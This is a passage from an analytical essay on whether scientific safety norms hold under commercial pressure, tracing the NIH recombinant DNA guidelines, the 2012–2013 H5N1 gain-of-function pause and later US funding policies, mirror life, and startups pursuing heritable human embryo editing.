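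NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

### Companies outside the rules

At first, the guidelines bound only NIH-supported research. Other federal agencies soon required the same of the scientists they funded, but nobody could require it of a company that took no federal money. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Judith Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that most of industry chose to comply.

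NIH had considerable power over its own grantees. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School could not use his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months while investigators looked into missing paperwork. They eventually concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules. Genentech had no NIH grant to lose, and when Boyer's university laboratory made bacteria produce the hormone somatostatin in 1977, nobody sent NIH the usual safety agreement, because Genentech had paid for the work by contract.

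There is some direct evidence that companies complied. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, recalls in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted plans for large-scale production. The committee had to decide whether to meet in private to protect the companies' trade secrets. But this evidence covers only what the companies chose to submit. A firm that ignored the guidelines had no duty to tell anybody, so the lack of known breaches in industry is much weaker evidence of compliance than it would be for universities.

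The companies had reason to fear rules stricter than the NIH guidelines. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped recombinant DNA research within the city until early 1977, and other towns held hearings. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) reported that the expected federal law would cover industrial laboratories that had so far escaped regulation. Many scientists also wanted regulation to cover industry. Maxine Singer (1977), one of the organisers of Asilomar, warned a colleague about the complications of multiple local rules and urged that the NIH guidelines apply to all recombinant DNA research, including industry's.

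Legislation also threatened commercial secrecy. In 1977, Norman Latker, a government patent official, warned universities that a Senate bill would affect all research plans in the field, even those without federal funding. His particular worry in the *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* was how to protect information once the government held it. A firm might well prefer to show the RAC a few plans it had chosen itself.

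That motive is inferred from the timing, and it cannot be the whole explanation. None of the bills passed, and the pressure in Congress had faded by the end of 1978, yet companies were still submitting plans in 1980. By then they had another reason, because Joseph Califano, the health secretary, had told the Food and Drug Administration and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private research. A company that hoped to sell a drug needed FDA approval anyway, and a favourable review from the RAC could help. Fredrickson was later pleased that the committee had prevented delays between the laboratory and the factory. Companies could also keep working while they complied with containment rules, so containment cost them much less than a pause would have.

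### The race for the insulin gene

The best-documented breach happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which was bound by the rules. Diabetics then relied on animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions, and bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might produce a better drug. Several laboratories began with the rat gene. A UCSF group under William Rutter and Howard Goodman was competing with Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard and a team at the City of Hope hospital.

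To clone the gene, a researcher put it into a plasmid and grew bacteria that copied both. The guidelines allowed only plasmids that NIH had certified. Two postdoctoral researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed a particularly convenient one, pBR322, and in January 1977 the RAC approved it provisionally, pending more safety data. Boyer telephoned the news to his laboratory, where a colleague told Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich started cloning with pBR322 and, according to Cook-Deegan, did not realise that the committee's approval was different from certification by the NIH director. Peter Seeburg, another postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

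Ullrich and others learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February. They then stopped making new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had, and on 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the insulin gene. In mid-March Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH, and they decided against a formal report. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then cloned the gene again in pMB9, an older plasmid that NIH certified in April. Rutter and Goodman announced the cloning at a press conference in May and did not mention the breach.

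The breach became public through Nicholas Wade of *Science*, who telephoned NIH on 9 September with questions about an uncertified plasmid. The head of NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently learned of the breach from that call. Wade's article appeared three weeks later. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) repeated the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the experiment as soon as they realised their error, but they had waited six weeks. Rutter told a Senate subcommittee in November that commercial interests had not spurred the work with pBR322 and that none of it was related to Genentech. UCSF and NIH investigated, and the outcome was "no further action".

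NIH could be much harsher. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required permission. He lost several grants before they were due to end, resigned as head of his department, and for three years had to attach the report on his conduct to new grant applications. Cline had deceived his patients and colleagues, which made his offence more serious than the premature use of a plasmid that turned out to be safe.

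More about UCSF emerged when the University of California sued Eli Lilly over the university's insulin patents. Cook-Deegan reprints the findings of the federal judge who ruled against the university in 1995. Goodman's handwritten notes recorded a call to Lilly on 9 March 1977, a week after Ullrich had confirmed the clone, and a meeting on 12 March at which Genentech offered money, shares and consulting work. After another call to Genentech on 15 March, Goodman wrote, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge found that the researchers had knowingly violated the guidelines after 4 February, had kept the purified DNA when they destroyed the bacteria, and had published data from it as though they had used pMB9. He also found that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate, and that the researchers kept using the results because of commercial interests.

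Lilly had an obvious interest in making the breach look deliberate, and its expert witness was Gilbert, whose laboratory had been one of UCSF's rivals. Goodman's notes are harder to dismiss because he wrote them at the time, but they begin in March. Confusion about the rules and the race for scientific credit are enough to explain why Ullrich used the plasmid in January and why the group carried on through February. Commercial interest is a more plausible explanation for what happened afterwards, when the group had something to sell and a reason to keep quiet about how it had obtained it.

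NIH also benefited from the silence, though Stetten may not have intended this. Congress was considering much tighter control in the spring of 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach at that time might have led to legislation.

The university did not lose its patents over the breach either. In 1997 an appeals court reversed the ruling that the university's conduct made them unenforceable. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, held that a reasonable patent examiner would not have considered compliance with NIH's guidelines important. The university still lost its claims to the insulin gene in the earlier patent, but only because it had claimed the gene for all vertebrates after describing just the rat gene. A laboratory that broke the safety rules to get ahead could therefore still benefit from its lead when it applied for a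 patent.

### Why the rules loosened

NIH published its first full revision of the guidelines in December 1978. It exempted many experiments and reduced the containment required for others. In January 1980 NIH lowered the requirements for most work with K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. More reductions followed in November, and in July 1981 NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few similar systems from the guidelines.

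One explanation is that scientists learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Fredrickson writes that within six months of their appearance the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. A workshop in June 1977 brought together old and new evidence about the bacteria. That month Roy Curtiss (1977), a RAC member who had supported the 1974 pause, objected to bills that would tighten control of work he had come to regard as harmless. Researchers also showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature.

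The other explanation is lobbying, which was extensive. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a campaign by scientists against legislation. NIH met representatives of drug companies while it was revising the guidelines in 1978. Commercial pressure is easiest to see in the limit on scale. From 1976 the guidelines limited cultures of recombinant organisms to 10 litres, far too little for a factory. In January 1980 opponents complained to the health secretary that industrial users were pressing hard for exemptions. They also argued that new NIH experiments had revealed more danger than expected, for example that recombinant DNA could survive for four days in sewage and in the human gut.

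Scientists were already asking for a revision when Genentech was less than a year old, and the largest exemptions went to K-12, the strain that researchers understood best. Both facts favour the explanation that the rules were relaxed because of new evidence rather than commercial pressure. Walters adds that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. This makes American lobbying alone a less likely explanation, but the support is modest because these countries' companies were competing with each other. The changes for K-12 fit the category of a norm revised because the evidence changed, although the scientists who judged that evidence also wanted to get on with their experiments. The large-scale exemptions are harder to separate from what companies wanted.

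Lobbying also failed to win the largest change it sought. In April 1981 the RAC discussed a proposal by Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, a signatory of the 1974 letter, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee's working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

The campaign against legislation mattered more for companies. Experiments with K-12 needed fewer precautions in 1981 than in 1976 because the evidence had improved, but firms could still decide for themselves whether to take those precautions because Congress had not passed a law requiring them. A Senate bill introduced in 1980 would have required anyone not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work, but Congress took no action on it. The edition of the guidelines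 in the Federal Register (1994) still had a separate section on voluntary compliance.

### The draft replacement of 2026

A rule enforced through grants covers a smaller share of research as private funding grows. According to NIH figures cited by Walters, federal spending on health research in the United States rose from $6.8 billion in 1986 to $13.4 billion in 1995, while industry spending rose from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. The federal share of the two combined fell from 52% to 42%.

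On 19 August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines after half a century. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) extends beyond recombinant DNA to laboratory research on human pathogens, toxins and genetically modified organisms other than plants, wherever there is a known or potential risk to human health. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a separate White House policy of July 2026 that restricts dangerous gain-of-function research.

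The draft would bind anyone whose research NIH supports, even in part. It would also cover research that others fund at any institution receiving NIH money, so a university could not avoid the policy by having a company fund an experiment. A biotechnology company that takes no NIH money would remain outside the policy, much as Genentech was outside NIH's rules in 1976. NIH asked the public how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions the policy would not cover.

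Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The requirements would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, which means spring 2027 at the earliest. The existing guidelines stay in force until NIH replaces them.

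## Gain-of-function research: pauses in a field with little commerce

Influenza researchers voluntarily paused gain-of-function experiments in January 2012 and ended the pause a year later. Companies had little to gain from the experiments, so the episode helps to show whether a norm set by researchers can weaken even with little commercial pressure.

The dispute began in September 2011 at a conference in Malta, where Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced his group's work on the bird flu virus H5N1, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Fouchier's group and another under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between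 ferrets, which flu researchers often use as substitutes for humans.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts from outside the government, to review both manuscripts. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication. It first advised *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

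### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

By then the researchers had stopped this work. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012) announced in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* that 39 influenza scientists would pause for 60 days. According to Nature's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the pause covered both research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals and experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Grady (2012) wrote in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* that such suspensions were almost unheard of, and that the only other one in the United States was the recombinant DNA pause.

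In February, before the 60 days were up, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting recommended that the pause continue until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for further work. The researchers agreed, so the pause no longer had a fixed end date and its length depended on governments.

In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that scientists with approval from their own governments and institutions should resume. They thought scientists in countries that had not yet decided should wait, but that it would be unreasonable to make everyone wait for the slowest country. The governments that had decided disagreed about containment. Canada's public health agency wanted the highest level for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between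 people, while a Dutch advisory commission accepted the enhanced level 3 conditions already in the Rotterdam group's permit.

On 23 January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one more scientist declared the pause over, saying it had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, lists the Netherlands and China among the places where work could restart. Japan and the United States were still reviewing their rules.

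The American delay mattered because NIH had funded both ferret studies. Kawaoka said his work would have to wait for the American guidelines. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks, but only the part of his work that NIH did not pay for. So for a time, experiments in the same Rotterdam laboratory were under different rules depending on who funded them.

### Whether the danger already existed in nature

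The signatories argued mainly that H5N1 might become able to spread between mammals in nature. In their October commentary, Fouchier and colleagues pointed out that some of the relevant mutations were already present in circulating viruses. A pause would leave this danger in place and delay knowledge that might improve surveillance and the choice of vaccines.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely nature is to produce such a virus, how much the experiments would help if it did, and how likely a laboratory is to release one first. The commentary did not quantify any of these. It also said that nobody could fully assess the natural risk without more experiments. This makes the argument partly circular, since the size of that risk was the main reason for doing the experiments, though a pause could not have produced data on the natural risk either.

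Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told CIDRAP that ending the pause was "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. He also objected that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the WHO and NIH meetings on the subject, and that neither organisation had held the broader, Asilomar-style discussion it had promised. An editorial in *Nature*, which had published Kawaoka's study, agreed that an independent assessment was still lacking. It also credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the safety precautions.

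Michael Osterholm, who directed CIDRAP and sat on the advisory board, thought the research should go ahead and trusted both groups to do it carefully. He worried that other laboratories, including some at vaccine companies and universities, might use the published details with less care.

Ebright's complaint about who did the judging is strong, because the people whose experiments were on hold also decided when the hold had served its purpose. But they did not break their own terms. In their original statement they asked for time to discuss the work, and WHO's condition was that the authorities make decisions. Neither the statement nor the condition required the independent assessment that the critics wanted. The weakness was in the terms, which people who wanted to resume had written or accepted.

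### Credit and grants as motives

The signatories did not give rivalry for credit as a reason for ending the pause, and few researchers would, so any role it played can only be inferred. The pause stopped experiments but not publication. The two ferret papers appeared in May and June 2012 while it was in force, so Fouchier and Kawaoka still got credit for the work they had finished. By January 2013, the signatories stood to gain credit for their next results if experiments resumed, and Fouchier was telling reporters what he and others were eager to find out.

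Grants depended on those results too. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites NIH figures for the agency's spending on influenza research, which rose from $196 million in 2006 to $261 million in 2007 as worry grew that flu viruses might adapt to people and spread. These sums cover all influenza research, so they show only that the NIH wanted this kind of work. A permanent halt would have cut the signatories off from research that fitted the agency's priorities.

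If the race for credit had been the main cause, the scientists furthest ahead should have been the keenest to resume. They were, since the leaders of both ferret studies called for an end to the pause three months before the joint letter. But they might have been just as keen without rivals, because scientists usually think their own line of research is valuable. Kawaoka's position is harder to explain by rivalry alone. He argued for ending the pause even though American rules would keep his own experiments on hold and let some of Fouchier's restart. If he had cared only about beating Fouchier's group in Rotterdam, he would have had a reason to ask for more time. Still, he gave up little, because NIH expected its guidelines within weeks.

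The signatories ended the pause together, in a public letter, rather than dropping out one at a time as each saw others leave. A shared interest in resuming research explains this better than a race between individuals does, though a race may have made people less patient. Both motives can arise without companies, investors or customers. A researcher-set pause can evidently end within about a year without commercial pressure, at least when the people it binds also decide when it is over.

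### From a voluntary pause to funding rules

The US government soon turned part of the signatories' argument into a rule. On 21 February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued a framework for deciding whether to fund research of this kind on H5N1. The first of its seven criteria, which Epstein considers the most important, is that the virus could arise through natural evolution. If a virus would never appear outside a laboratory, research on it protects people only from a danger that the research creates. Officials above the funding agency also had to review each proposal, which gave some protection against the agency's interest in approving it.

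Accidents then led to a much broader halt. In 2014 government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. These incidents did not involve enhanced pathogens, but they showed that well-equipped laboratories make mistakes. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, called for curtailing the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until a quantitative risk assessment was complete. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely, and that its benefits were hard to assess in advance because results are often unexpected.

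In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could make exceptions for work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. In the meantime, a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, completed a formal analysis of risks and benefits. HHS lifted the pause for its own research in December 2017, when it had a new review system in place. The pause stayed in force for any other agency without such a system.

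The 2017 system covered enhanced pathogens likely to spread widely and cause serious illness or death in people. It reviewed only four proposals in seven years. HHS approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. If not, most of the relevant research went unreviewed.

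The government issued a new policy in May 2024, partly in response to COVID-19 and to concerns about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter control, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the government would tell the public about the risky projects. Epstein objects that the policy dropped the principle that a pathogen must be a plausible natural threat before anyone makes it.

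That policy stood until July 2026, but work on its replacement began within a year. An executive order of 5 May 2025 directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write stricter rules. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update*. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH would also end support for projects run by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Lipsitch cautiously welcomed the order, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, while other experts called its wording too vague and broad. The suspension still covered 40 projects in summer 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

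### The policy of July 2026

The new rules arrived in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. Earlier policies had mostly required extra review. This one bans federal funding for research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

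- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive funding, but a single independent panel must first review it, and the researchers must show how they will prevent the outcome. Panel members must have no conflicts of interest, which partly addresses Ebright's 2013 complaint. The scientist who leads a project still makes the first judgement about whether it falls under the policy. Each year, the panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project falls outside it.

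Researchers who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the policy can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and their employers may face the same penalties. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including designing new biological agents on a computer, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

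The policy forbids federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, and for research outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern. If other research abroad could pose a threat and local oversight looks inadequate, the agency must assess the threat and the oversight before it pays.

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the panel and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Lists of foreign entities of concern were also due on 17 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, said that NIH was still working with other agencies on how to apply the policy. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page said that suspended projects would stay suspended until NIH had its own requirements. Searches in early December found neither the guidance nor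 the lists, though they could easily have missed a recent notice.

The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the panel both exist, so a delay in either does not allow anyone to resume. On this point the federal rules are much stronger than the researchers' pause of 2012, which the signatories could end whenever they agreed that it had served its purpose. But a slow agency can also delay harmless research indefinitely.

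In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the policy as the first explicit ban on work that could endanger American lives. Vangie Dennis, a nurse and health care consultant outside government, also saw merit in it. She said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the decision reflected an emphasis on reducing safety and security risks while continuing to support research.

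The American Society for Microbiology expects the ban to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on facilities and training instead. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon (2026) she thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive.

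The text supports Lipsitch's reading. It bans seven outcomes, but only where the consequences could be serious, and a footnote calls for reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Officials could approve most projects or refuse nearly all of them, depending on how much weight they give those qualifications.

### Research the government does not pay for

All these American policies work mainly through federal funding. Epstein explains that the executive branch needs statutory authority to control research that private bodies fund and carry out. In the first footnote of the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. An interagency group is to explore the options.

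The policy applies indirectly to some privately funded work. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report any that meets the policy's definitions to its main federal funder each year. But when the money is private, the policy only encourages the university to stop such work. It also lets agencies treat these reports as confidential business information, so the public may learn little from them.

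Equivalent checks are voluntary for institutions without federal money, but under the policy, neglecting them may affect future eligibility for grants and contracts. This would give a company that hopes to sell vaccines to the government a reason to carry them out. A company with private investors and no interest in federal contracts would lack that incentive, and it could do any of the seven kinds of research without breaking the policy. It would still have to obey other laws, such as the security rules for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens.

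So far the gap has mattered less than it would in a more commercial field. When the state pays for most of the research, it can use grants to influence most of the people who might do it. If companies found a profitable use for enhanced pathogens, grants would influence a smaller share of those people, as happened in health research generally when industry spending grew.

### Mirror life

In December 2024 scientists called on their colleagues not to build mirror life, organisms made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural living things. The proposed norm covered work that nobody could yet sell. A mirror microbe could in theory threaten all life on Earth. 虎嗅网 reported that no government had yet passed a law against making one and that scientists disagreed about a ban.

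The call gained some official support in the United States nineteen months later, when the July 2026 policy listed the creation of mirror organisms as a way of making a biological agent more harmful. That puts it in the first of the seven banned categories. The policy codifies part of the norm, with its usual limits: federal money cannot pay for building a mirror organism, but a privately funded laboratory can still try to build one.

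It is too early to say that the norm has held, because nobody has yet had to give up a product or a customer to keep it. A legislature would face less opposition to a ban now than later, since no firm has built a business that a ban would destroy. The policy covers mirror organisms but does not mention mirror-image molecules on their own. If companies started to sell such molecules, some might want a living mirror cell to produce them cheaply, and the scientists' request would then have a commercial cost for the first time.

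## Heritable genome editing after 2018

Like mirror life today, heritable genome editing had no customers for years. Since the end of 2023, however, entrepreneurs have founded several companies to edit human embryos. These companies face two norms that are easy to confuse. One forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The other is an informal reluctance to edit human embryos at all, even in a laboratory dish where they will never become babies.

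Nearly every scientific body that has considered the rule against using edited embryos for a pregnancy supports it. There was never as clear a norm against editing embryos in laboratory research. In 2015 the organisers of the first international summit on human gene editing said that such research should go ahead, as long as nobody used the embryos for a pregnancy.

### He Jiankui and the dispute over a moratorium

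In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed that a third edited child had been born. It sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. He told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that the children were healthy, but Zimmer (2026) reports that no one has independently confirmed this.

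The Chinese court said He Jiankui and two colleagues had wanted fame and profit. Fame seems the better explanation, because he had no product on sale and no commercial rival was close behind him. Thousands of people could use CRISPR by then, so it is also unsurprising that one of them thought the experiment worthwhile, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

The norm against heritable editing survived He Jiankui's breach of it. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* describes his as the only publicly known case in which edited embryos led to births. His prison sentence probably deterred others, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. The editing technique also worked too poorly to tempt many people. Scientific American's *CRISPR Gene Editing in Human Embryos Wreaks Chromosome Mayhem* describes three studies from 2020 in which editing embryos with CRISPR-Cas9 caused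 large unwanted changes near the target. Scientists therefore gave up very little by obeying the rule for several years after He's announcement.

Most scientists condemned He's experiment but disagreed about what should follow. In March 2019 Eric Lander, who then led the Broad Institute, and 17 other scientists and ethicists proposed a moratorium in *Nature*. Governments would pledge to allow no pregnancies from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow such pregnancies if it gave public notice, examined the case openly and had broad domestic support. The proposal exempted laboratory research. One signatory was Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause on recombinant DNA in 1974.

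George Daley, Robin Lovell-Badge and Julie Steffann preferred to define a responsible path towards a first clinical use rather than impose a moratorium. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, also thought fixed rules were unwise while the science was changing so fast. Neither side wanted a pregnancy soon. The practical difference was that a moratorium would require a government to decide openly to let work begin, whereas if there were only a list of conditions, a scientist or company could claim to have met them.

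In 2020 an international commission set up by the US National Academies of Medicine and Sciences and Britain's Royal Society said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make the intended change reliably and without harmful extra changes. It said the first uses should be for serious diseases caused by a single gene, and should introduce only variants that are already common in people. According to Undark, the commission also found it hard to imagine a way to check every cell of an embryo before implantation. In 2023 the organisers of the third international summit on human genome editing, in London, concluded that researchers had not yet shown the procedure to be safe and effective, and that society had not finished debating it.

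A company could therefore fairly say that the pregnancy rule had ended on its own terms if the company met the technical conditions and the public debate had reached a conclusion. But a company with investors has a strong interest in declaring the conditions met early.

### Four companies

Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, was unusually open about wanting to improve healthy children. Alexander and Swetlitz (2025), in *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push*, reported that the company was about 18 months old and looking for money. On its website, the company asked why only tall people should have access to tall genes. Chase Denecke, a co-founder, suggested on a podcast that it might first test gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules for clinical studies. Bootstrap Bio had reportedly closed by March 2026, although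 Undark's article that spring still described its plans in the present tense.

NPR (2025) described another company, the Manhattan Project, as the first to announce publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Eriona Hysolli soon joined its founder, Cathy Tie, as co-founder, and the company was renamed Manhattan Genomics. It said it would prevent diseases such as cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia. It campaigned to change American law rather than avoid it, seeking revisions to both the budget rider that blocks trials and the ban on federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, lists the fertility specialist Norbert Gleicher among the company's recruits.

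Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because of what Tie called a conflict between its founders. On 19 March she launched Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States, under independent ethical oversight and within federal and state rules. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the new company was testing its technology on cells in New York by September. It is unclear how much money either company raised.

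Preventive has raised about $30 million, some of it from Brian Armstrong of Coinbase. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning it aims to do some social good as well as make a profit. It says it wants to find out whether the newest editing tools can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Co-founder Lucas Harrington says the work is still preclinical, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics.

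Tie fits the idea that new entrants are the most likely to test a rule. She dropped out of college to start a genetic screening company, later founded a telemedicine business, and was little known in biotechnology until 2025 (Cross 2026, *Q&A*). Harrington and Preventive fit it less well. Harrington is a former student of Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR, and Preventive's advisers include one of the inventors of prime editing, a newer tool that can rewrite DNA without cutting both strands. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University, became an adviser in October 2025.

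Colleagues evidently do not punish people for working towards an edited baby the way they punished He for making one. The advisers may still accept the pregnancy rule. Amato thinks some people in these companies are naive about what could go wrong, and in June 2025 she expected the technology to need another three to five years. But the stigma that might once have kept respected scientists away from such a company has weakened.

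### A medical market of a dozen births

Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already avoid doing so by using in vitro fertilisation (IVF), testing the embryos and implanting one without the disease. This fails when every embryo will inherit the condition, for instance when a disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and both parents have two. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The researchers thought the estimate was probably too high, partly because some of these diseases shorten lives.

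A dozen customers a year cannot support much of an industry. If Preventive treated all of them for ten years, it would have to charge each couple $250,000 just to recover the $30 million it has raised, before paying for trials or decades of follow-up. Harrington estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, twelve treatments would bring in $60,000 a year.

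There are more such couples elsewhere. The 2020 commission estimated that India might have up to 200 couples certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands whose embryos would all carry the mutations for sickle cell disease. These couples have a real need, but many could not pay enough to attract an American investor.

The larger market is IVF itself, which accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023. Amato suggests that editing could eventually help an older woman who produces only a few embryos, some of them affected by a disease. But current methods require editing an embryo well before anyone can test it, so doctors would have to edit the healthy embryos too.

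Max Berry of Nucleostream drew a different conclusion from the same small numbers, telling the Berkeley meeting in 2025 that editing embryos to cure disease has no real benefit and that enhancement is the only purpose. He said most people in the room wanted a smarter baby. Undark reports that experts doubt editing would work for a trait like intelligence, because many genes and a child's surroundings shape it. Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, told Zimmer that scientists could probably combine three or four edits in an embryo, perhaps five.

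The commission's conditions therefore limit a company to a market that probably cannot repay its investors. Wealthy backers may accept a loss, and Preventive's legal form allows it to pursue aims other than profit. But a company that needed ordinary returns would have a reason to press for wider uses, such as enhancement, as soon as it had permission for the narrow one.

### The Columbia experiment

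The research restraint became a public issue in June 2026, when Egli's laboratory posted a study of edited embryos online. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) used base editing, which nicks one strand of DNA and changes a single letter instead of cutting both strands. They edited PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, which produce a form of haemoglobin found mainly before birth. They chose these genes because they were already well studied. The embryos had no disease for the edits to correct.

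The team compared the results with those of CRISPR-Cas9 at the same sites. After Cas9 cut the DNA, more than a third of the tests failed to detect the targeted stretch, and two detected large deletions. None of the 124 samples with edits to PCSK9 showed a large deletion there. The two guide molecules, which steer the editor to its target, differed greatly in accuracy. The one for HBG also led to edits at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, whereas the one for PCSK9 caused almost none.

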